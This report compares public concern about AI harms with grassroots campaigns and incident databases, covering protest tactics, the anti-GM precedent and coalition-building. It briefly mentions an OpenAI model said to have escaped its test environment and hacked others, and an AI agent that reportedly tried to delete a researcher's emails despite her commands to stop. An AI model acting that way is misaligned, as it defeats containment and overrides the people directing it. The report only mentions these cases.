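|---|---|---|
| Data centres, energy, water and minerals | Highest willingness to act in the Lab's experiment | More than 800 US groups |
| Jobs and creative work | Near the top for Trippenbach and colleagues, middling for the Lab | Unions and artists; little for people without a union |
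| Children, chatbot users and sexual deepfakes | Near the top for Trippenbach and colleagues | Parents and survivors, with professional help |
| Weapons and war | Most threatening in the Lab's research | Some employees; mostly professional organisations |
| Surveillance and automated decisions | 76 per cent of Americans concerned about surveillance | Mostly professional organisations |
| Concentrated power and false information | Two of the top three worries for Clearer Thinking | Part of broader campaigns such as Pull The Plug |
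| Misuse, including scams | One of the top three worries for Clearer Thinking | Very little |
| Loss of control | Extinction last in two experiments | PauseAI, Stop AI and others |

Grassroots activity matches public feeling most clearly on data centres. The clearest mismatch is on scams, where public feeling is strong but there is little grassroots activity, perhaps because the culprit is an unknown criminal and the victims don't know one another. Loss of control, by contrast, has well-organised grassroots groups, although the average person finds it less motivating than any other subject.

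### Whether to lead with extinction

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concludes that AI-safety campaigners should open with nearer harms. It compares February's London march with a petition against a Pennsylvania data centre, which more than 1,800 people signed, but comparing marchers with signatures exaggerates the gap. The paper's better evidence is the Lab's experiment and the history of Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, helped to produce the law, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots.

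Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) gives American campaigners similar advice. It recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then mentioning catastrophe. The recommended message ends with specific rules, such as government tests and a "kill switch".

Extinction may still be a good subject for some campaigns. Average scores don't show how strongly a few people feel, and PauseAI needs thousands of committed members more than millions of mildly concerned people. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction preceded September's surge of sign-ups to PauseAI UK, and a warning from someone who has just left a leading company is probably more persuasive than a paragraph in a survey. ControlAI has also had success raising extinction with lawmakers, who can act on it without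 a mass movement.

Vivid details also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Although hypothetical, it was more compelling than real news reports. In experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

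### Moderate and extreme protests

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how protest tactics affect people's views of a movement in six experiments, published in 2020 as *The Activist's Dilemma*. Participants read about protests for causes such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, then rated the movement. The researchers called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Examples included blocking highways and vandalising property.

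One comparison used three levels of protest. Identification is how much people felt they had in common with the movement, and higher average ratings mean more identification or support.

| Protest described | Identification | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| Extreme | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Highly extreme | 2.28 | 2.62 |

All the falls are less than half a point on the rating scale. The researchers suggest that people judged the extreme protests immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so withdrew their support. The last row fits this explanation less well, because identification fell again but support barely changed. In five of the six experiments, negative reactions to the protesters also reduced support for their cause, largely regardless of participants' politics.

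Experiments that use invented articles may be a poor guide to real campaigns because every participant reads about the protest. In practice, newspapers may ignore a polite march and put a blockade on the front page. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 5 per cent of them, while a million hear about a blockade and it wins over only 1 per cent. The march gains 500 supporters and the blockade 10,000. The blockade might also turn many other people against the cause over months of news coverage, and a single rating taken straight after reading can't measure that effect.

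People are also bad at predicting which messages will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate messages on 350,000 people. When asked, people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told them what to do worked better in the test. That makes surveys about hypothetical AI protests less convincing, though an urgent message is much milder than a blockade.

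### When radicals help moderates

An extreme protest may damage the group that carries it out but help others in the same movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published experiments on climate and animal-rights campaigns in which one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group, which seemed more reasonable by comparison. Willer and Feinberg had also worked on *The Activist's Dilemma*, whose finding is compatible with this one because it concerns a different group.

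Evidence from a real campaign supports the same conclusion. Researchers from Social Change Lab and elsewhere surveyed British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else that week could have affected their views.

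PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI's blockades in the same way if people can tell the two groups apart. People can do that more easily in an experiment that describes both groups than from a short news item about "AI protesters". Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on moderate and extreme AI protests.

In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, according to Holdo's *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026). She had refused to move when police broke up a blockade of OpenAI that she had helped organise. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety for a cause. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, objected that a non-violent protester was going to jail while the heads of companies that warn of extinction were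 not.

Tegmark's complaint may rally existing supporters, but it's unclear whether it would recruit new ones. In Ostarek and colleagues' trial, messages about the unfair treatment of protesters made people no more willing to act than an unrelated text did. Messages about companies using the courts against protesters made people more willing to act, mainly by making them angry.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

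Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is an encouraging precedent for people who want to stop a technology before it causes a disaster. Few Europeans knew what GM technology was in the mid-1980s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

The outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were among the events that helped, though they had little to do with GM crops. They came as the first GM imports arrived, and press coverage became more hostile. Several governments introduced national bans in 1997. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients in 1998, and its main competitors followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which in effect stopped approvals across the European Union for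 several years.

Many of the protests were small. Some activists dressed as superheroes and occupied offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company. Others destroyed crops in test fields, which made trials more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the regulatory freeze also gave companies less reason to run them.

The comparison with GM crops is weakest for campaigns to pause AI. Europe kept GM crops out of most of its fields, while American farmers went on to plant more than 70 million hectares of them. That was a success for Europeans who didn't want the crops nearby, but a European pause on frontier AI would not remove the danger of losing control of it if American or Chinese companies continued. The precedent is more useful for campaigns against face recognition or data centres, where a national or local ban can protect the people who want it.

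GM food also offered shoppers few obvious benefits, so supermarkets could drop it without annoying them. More than a billion people use AI, and many would miss it. Governments didn't see GM crops as essential to military power. The anti-GM campaign also had allies in office, including Green parties, while pause campaigners have few.

GM campaigners built on a series of shocks. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that such events amplify existing movements rather than create new ones, and suggests that a disaster involving an autonomous weapon could amplify the movement on AI. The strike on the school in Minab might have done so if AI's role had been clearer.

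### Whether AI-safety work should keep away from activism

Some people in AI safety think protests damage their cause even when the protesters behave well. Many members of the public associate activists with blocked roads, vandalised art and exaggerated claims. Safety researchers rely on access and a reputation for accuracy, and they could lose both if they march with similar placards. Officials may start to see their technical advice as campaigning, and friends inside AI companies may stop talking to them. Protests could also tie AI safety to one political party, as happened with climate policy in the United States.

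The case for activism, which PauseAI's plan for a treaty assumes, is that good advice often isn't enough. Politicians sometimes ask why nobody is protesting if the danger is so serious. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If they did, he thinks politicians would act for fear of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

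The experiments give opponents of activism good reason to worry about blockades, but much less reason to worry about peaceful marches, since moderate protests got the best ratings in *The Activist's Dilemma*. The experiments don't show how officials or company researchers react, which is the opponents' main concern. A reasonable compromise is to keep testing and protest in separate organisations. A laboratory that tests AI models can avoid demonstrations without asking PauseAI to stop holding them, and each can say publicly that it doesn't speak for the other.

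### One coalition or several

Supporters of broad coalitions argue that no single harm has enough active opponents to overcome the AI industry. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull The Plug, told Transformer that people campaigning on immediate harms and people campaigning on extinction both have good points and need to unite. The anti-GM campaign joined environmentalists with farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations. Artists could play a similar role now, because rules against training on their work without permission would also make frontier models harder to build. They could be useful allies without believing that AI might cause extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that hearing about extinction risk wouldn't make people care less about artists' complaints.

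Critics answer that the groups may want incompatible things, or things that one policy can't deliver. A pause on frontier AI would not stop police face recognition or most autonomous weapons, which use more specialised systems. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, add that "AI" has no single coherent meaning, and that protesting against it as one powerful thing reinforces the companies' hype. Protests against "AI" may suggest that chatbots, benefit algorithms and targeting software are one unstoppable force, when different people chose to buy each of them and could stop.

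That criticism applies more to slogans than to alliances. Groups can march together and still take separate demands to separate officials, or they can unite behind one measure that helps several of them, such as independent inspections of AI systems. The danger is greatest when the shared demand is vague. Nearly every AI campaign could accept PauseAI's "slow down", but a minister could claim to have met it by ordering another review.

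## Directories of campaigns set against records of harm

Fraud is the largest group of harms among recent additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. None of 18 campaigns taken from the AI Resist List, a directory launched in May 2026, is about fraud. This may reflect the strong biases in both records rather than a real gap, since a consumer organisation that fights scams may never describe itself as resisting AI.

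### How the directories chose their entries

The journalist Karen Hao leads the AI Resist List, which a team of researchers and journalists built. In her launch announcement, quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026), she counted roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", projects that are building alternatives.

Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the AI Resist List, explain in *Tech Futures* that the team sorted entries by nine "pillars of support" on which AI companies depend: narratives, funding, data, resource extraction, data centres, labour, adoption, surveillance and policy. The team took this idea from a guide to resisting authoritarian governments. A pillar is a place where campaigners can apply pressure, so it doesn't necessarily identify the harm they object to. The list's home page also criticises large generative systems such as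 ChatGPT and the companies behind them, which is a different target from that of a campaign against criminals who use those systems.

The choice of researchers also affected the entries. Two fellows of the Migration and Technology Monitor, a Syrian journalist and a reporter on the US-Mexico border, did the first round of research. According to *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026), the team deliberately focused on the Global South, which accounts for nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region. The team also contacted every group and listed only those that consented, except for one individual whose case was already documented in a lawsuit. Requiring consent protects people in danger, but it may leave out campaigners who fear publicity.

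Simsek and Yasar's 2025 report on AI resistance uses a broader definition that includes strikes, lawsuits, academic criticism and sabotage, such as artists altering their images so that AI models trained on them work badly. HIIG's summary gives five reasons for resistance: economic worries, opaque or biased systems, safety, threats to democracy and environmental damage. Simsek and Yasar chose the six areas the report covers because resistance was particularly active there, so it is a good guide to where campaigning is strong but almost no help in finding gaps.

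### Sorting the AI Resist List by harm

Molnar, Ruth and Meyers, and a partial copy of the list's page together name 18 of the roughly 30 entries. The table groups these 18 by the harm each mainly concerns.

| Harm group | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, energy, water and minerals | New Mexico Environmental Law Center; Movimiento por un Uruguay Sustentable; Quili.ai; Memetivism; Friends of the Congo | 5 |
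| Jobs and creative work | JMITU, a Japanese union; Kaiser Permanente mental-health workers; CODE AI, in the Philippines; Data Labelers Association; Kauna Malgwi's care programme for data workers | 5 |
| Surveillance, discrimination and automated decisions by the state | O Panóptico; AlgorithmWatch's form for reporting injustice | 2 |
| Concentrated power, elections and false information | South Island School, Hong Kong; DI.DAY, a movement for independence from big technology companies | 2 |
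| Loss of control | None | 0 |
| Misuse for cyberattack, biological weapons or fraud | None | 0 |
| Children, chatbot users and sexual deepfakes | None | 0 |
| Weapons and war | None | 0 |
| Several groups at once | Amazon employees' open letter | 1 |
| None of the eight groups | Microslop; Better Images of AI; Slow LLM | 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. JMITU asked a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the AI data that helped to set wages, and the two sides settled on terms favouring the union. The dispute was about an automated decision, but it counts under jobs because the decision-maker was an employer. More than 1,000 employees signed the Amazon letter, which opposed dirty energy, the use of AI for violence or deportation, and decisions made without staff.

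The three entries outside the eight groups concern the quality and image of AI. Slow LLM, for example, is a browser plug-in that makes chatbots absurdly slow so that users ask themselves what they are waiting for. Quili.ai also used humour, but for a local cause. Residents of Quilicura, near Santiago, posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 prompts to draw attention to what AI takes from communities and river basins like theirs.

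The four zeros reflect the list's purpose more than the amount of campaigning. Parents, deepfake survivors, Stop Killer Robots and PauseAI all campaign on harms that have a zero here. The other dozen or so entries could also change the ranking. If they all concerned weapons, for instance, weapons would rank first.

### How incident databases find harm

The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People submit reports, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The process is slow but produces reliable records. They are biased towards famous cases and English-language news because submitters and editors can add only what they come across and can read.

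Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) illustrates how much the record depends on where editors look. After reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in his group for political influence. Kosovo's true share of the world's political deepfakes is probably smaller, and a similar search in Albania or Bolivia might have found just as many incidents.

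The OECD's automated monitor scans news in many languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database added in all of 2025. The OECD monitor had about 17,600 entries by September, but these include hazards as well as incidents. One entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. A wider definition helps record dangers such as biological weapons, but frequent warnings can then make a harm look bigger than it is.

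Both databases rely on someone noticing that AI was involved and telling a journalist or an editor. According to a note on a chart published by NIST, the US standards institute, most harm from AI goes unreported. A claimant who loses a benefit without knowing that software flagged her will be missing from both, however many languages they cover.

### Campaigns and incidents in one table

The next table compares the 18 campaigns with the 257 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from February to July 2026. The incident figures combine Atherton's groups for May to July with those in the previous *AI Incident Roundup*. Many of the incidents happened earlier, and editors added them while catching up on old cases.

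| Harm group | AI Resist List entries | Incidents added |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattack, biological weapons or fraud | 0 | 54–65 |
| Children, chatbot users and sexual deepfakes | 0 | 43 |
| Concentrated power, elections and false information | 2 | 41 |
| Surveillance, discrimination and automated decisions by the state | 2 | 14 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 7–18 |
| Jobs and creative work | 5 | Up to 5 |
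| Weapons and war | 0 | 1 |
| Data centres, energy, water and minerals | 5 | 0 |
| Several groups or none | 4 | 81 |

Two rows have ranges because Atherton put 11 cases involving AI agents or hackers into a single group. The loss-of-control cases are minor compared with what PauseAI fears. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. Fraud accounts for 49 of the misuse cases. Without the 14 Kosovo cases, the row for power and false information falls from 41 to 27 but stays third.

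Jobs and data centres have the most campaigns and almost no recorded incidents, while misuse has the most incidents and no campaigns. Much of this mismatch comes from the definition of an incident, which requires an AI system to fail or someone to misuse it. A gas turbine in Memphis can pollute the air even if the computers it powers work correctly. Few people would report a gradual fall in illustrators' income as an incident either, although some performers appear among the cases of copied voices and faces in the table's last row.

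A longer record shows the same pattern. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a version of the AI Incident Database that MIT researchers have sorted using their own risk classification. Of the 1,498 incidents in that version up to June 2026, 567 involved malicious actors and only 24 involved socioeconomic or environmental harm. In an earlier version, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

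The 81 incidents in the last row of the table point to harms that the eight groups miss. They include 25 physical accidents, mostly involving robotaxis, robots and medical devices. Some other campaigners do act on these accidents. In 2023, for example, the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Another 29 incidents involve errors in formal documents, such as court filings that cite cases that don't exist.

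### When severity replaces the number of incidents

Counting incidents gives one fake image involving a student the same weight as a bombed school. The table shows how much the ranking changes under other measures. Its last row comes from the expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues.

| Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents added, February–July 2026 | Misuse comes first; weapons and data centres come last |
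| Deaths in those incidents | Weapons come first, then chatbots; fraud is near the bottom |
| Experts' estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | Dangerous AI capabilities come well above false information |

Weapons rank first because of a single case, the strike on the school in Minab, and would drop back to last if investigators found that AI had played no part in it. The chatbot records include suicides and several killings. Most of the fraud records describe lost money, such as the £140,000 a self-employed father in Somerset lost to a fake cryptocurrency scheme.

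One incident outside the eight groups could matter more than any of these. Google's earthquake-warning system underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent alerts to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died in Turkey alone, but nobody knows how many a warning would have saved. If even 1 per cent of those deaths were due to the failure, its death toll would be far higher than Minab's.

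In MIT's tracker, a language model scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts scored the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models matched the experts' final joint scores at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts' weak agreement makes that a low standard. A small difference in average severity between two harms would therefore mean little.

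Giudici and colleagues find from these scores that severity is most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. Concentration measures how unevenly the scores are spread, so a campaigner can't use this finding alone to identify the worst harms. For example, if nine incidents in one group score 0 and one scores 3, while all ten in another group score 3, an ordinary index of concentration is higher for the first group, although its average severity is a tenth of the second's.

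### Looking for the missing groups

When a directory lists no groups working on a harm, that is a reason to look for campaigners elsewhere. For fraud, they are easy to find among consumer organisations. In Britain, Which? campaigned for years to make banks repay people who had been tricked into sending money to criminals. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most of these victims, up to £85,000. The rule applies whether the criminal used a cloned voice or an ordinary phone call, so the campaign has done a lot for victims of AI fraud, though it doesn't look like a campaign about AI.

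People whose faces are used in scams also campaign against the scams. Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, sued Facebook in 2018 over fake adverts that used his name. He dropped the case after the company agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project and add a tool for reporting such adverts. Deepfakes of Lewis still appear in Atherton's records, including the one that fooled the Somerset father. In China, the actor Jin Dong called for stronger laws after scammers used AI-made videos of him to deceive fans, mostly older women (Stanford HAI). Famous people can get a company's attention, but victims may be too embarrassed to tell their families.

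Some organisations specialise in cyberattacks or biological misuse. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, runs a security helpline for activists and journalists, though helping people after an attack is different from campaigning over what AI companies release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, works on screening orders for synthetic DNA so that attackers can't buy the material for a pathogen. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests how much AI models know about handling viruses. These organisations mostly advise governments and companies, so they wouldn't appear in a count of protests.

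Concentrated power is more often an argument within other campaigns than a campaign of its own. Matilda da Rui of PauseAI told Shaastra that AI is becoming "an extremely centralised form of power". She worries that people who no longer have a meaningful economic role could lose political influence, even with a basic income. A supporter who shares that worry might join PauseAI, a union or a data-centre protest, and a directory would file the campaign under another harm. The AI Now Institute works on corporate power directly. DI.DAY, which began in Germany, holds monthly workshops on switching from the biggest companies' products to alternatives.

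A few organisations work on the welfare of AI systems, including Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and the United Foundation of AI Rights, which campaigns for protections in case some do. Nobody can say whether that is too little. If AI systems can suffer, the number affected could be enormous and a few small groups would be far too few, but if they can't, there is no harm to prevent. The coverage ratio can't settle this, because its denominator is the amount of harm, and people disagree about whether that is zero.

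### Who campaigns for the people affected

For some communities, it matters who speaks for them and whether they chose that person. The table lists groups for seven communities that often come up in discussions of AI harm. These groups are only examples, so the table can't show which community has the most support.

| Community | Main concerns | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | Deepfake scams; misleading chatbots | AARP, in the United States; Age UK |
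| Disabled people | Software that sets care hours or flags benefit claims | European Disability Forum; Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People |
| Welfare claimants | Fraud scores; wrongly cut benefits | TechTonic Justice; the Dutch union FNV |
| Migrants | Profiling and surveillance at borders | PICUM; Migration and Technology Monitor; Refugee Law Lab |
| Prisoners | AI monitoring of phone calls; risk scores | Worth Rises; Fair Trials |
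| Speakers of small languages | Tools that work badly; use of recordings without consent | Te Hiku Media; Masakhane |
| Indigenous peoples | Water for data centres; control over data | Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe; Te Hiku Media |

Most of these groups existed before they took up AI. AARP, which has tens of millions of members, already had a helpline for fraud victims, so it could respond to voice cloning without starting a new campaign. An organisation like that might also ask for the chatbot protections that older people lack, but it would have to put those protections ahead of pensions and health care.

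Disabled people and welfare claimants have often fought the same systems. In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, with help from Foxglove, demanded that the British government explain software that the coalition believed was singling out disabled claimants for fraud investigations. In the United States, TechTonic Justice grew out of legal-aid work in Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's hours of home care. Its founder, Kevin De Liban, won a state court ruling against the algorithm in 2018. These campaigns depended on claimants who knew that their care or payments had changed and on lawyers who could find out why.

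People who had reported on borders from personal experience did the initial research for the AI Resist List, but none of its 18 entries mainly concerns migration. The list's consent rule may partly explain this, because an undocumented person whom a border system has misidentified could lose far more from publicity than a union or a school could. Organisations such as PICUM can speak without taking that risk, but migrants then have less control over what those organisations ask for.

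Prisoners have even less opportunity to campaign, since most can't use the internet freely and prison staff may listen to their calls. Worth Rises, a US group that opposes companies profiting from prisons, has objected to software that searches those calls for signs of crime. Fair Trials works on earlier parts of the criminal process, on predictive policing and risk scores. Incident databases record some wrongful arrests. Atherton's records include the case of a Tennessee woman who reportedly spent months in jail after a face-recognition error. The databases are less likely to record the case of a correctly convicted prisoner who loses parole because of a bad score, since the press has little sympathy for such people.

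For speakers of small languages, the main harm may never be recorded as an incident. Stanford HAI reports that several leading AI models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Someone who gets a useless answer in that dialect will probably switch to standard Slovenian or give up. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech-recognition tool for Māori with its community's consent. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, also builds language tools. A count of protests would miss both groups, although they address the problem directly.

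Indigenous campaigns may also look like ordinary environmental disputes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe in Nevada is fighting data centres that could divert water from its lake. A project tracker would probably record this as local opposition to construction, but the tribe is also contesting who controls a lake its people depended on long before the companies arrived.

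### Why a harm may have few campaigners

The lack of an identifiable victim, a common explanation for a shortage of campaigners, fits biological misuse but not other harms.

| | Identifiable victims | No identifiable victims yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong grassroots campaign** | Chatbot deaths; sexual deepfakes | Loss of control |
| **Little grassroots campaigning found** | Fraud | Biological misuse |

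PauseAI has recruited volunteers to campaign against a disaster that hasn't happened, so a harm can attract campaigners before it has victims. Fraud has thousands of identifiable victims with documented losses, but they rarely know one another, and no comparable movement has formed.

A second explanation is that campaigners have no obvious target to put pressure on, since a fraudster abroad, for example, won't answer a petition. This is a better explanation of why a campaign is slow to start than of why nobody could run one, because the person who causes a harm isn't always the best target. Which? targeted the banks, and Martin Lewis targeted the company that carried the adverts. Deepfake campaigners asked app stores to remove Grok instead of trying to find every user who had made an image. Campaigners against AI fraud could press social networks to check who pays for investment adverts,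 or phone companies to block faked numbers.

Experts and officials may also be dealing with the harm already. For example, judges can check citations in court documents and fine lawyers who file false ones, so a protest march would add very little. Atherton's records contain several such fines.

Biological misuse partly fits this explanation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also find that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Specialists who persuade a company to add a safeguard may therefore be unable to make the company keep it when a rival offers a cheaper product without one. A public campaign for binding rules could help those specialists, even if its members knew little about biology.

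It may also be right for some harms to have few campaigners. Organising against a harm that courts already control takes time away from harms that officials ignore. A campaign that described exactly how AI might help to spread a disease could give an attacker useful information. Some communities would rather build their own tools than protest, and others have good reasons to avoid attention. The case for having few campaigners is strongest when someone is measurably reducing the harm and the people affected can object if that stops. It is weakest for benefit algorithms, border profiling and prison surveillance, because the officials who would have to deal with the harm are the ones using the system.
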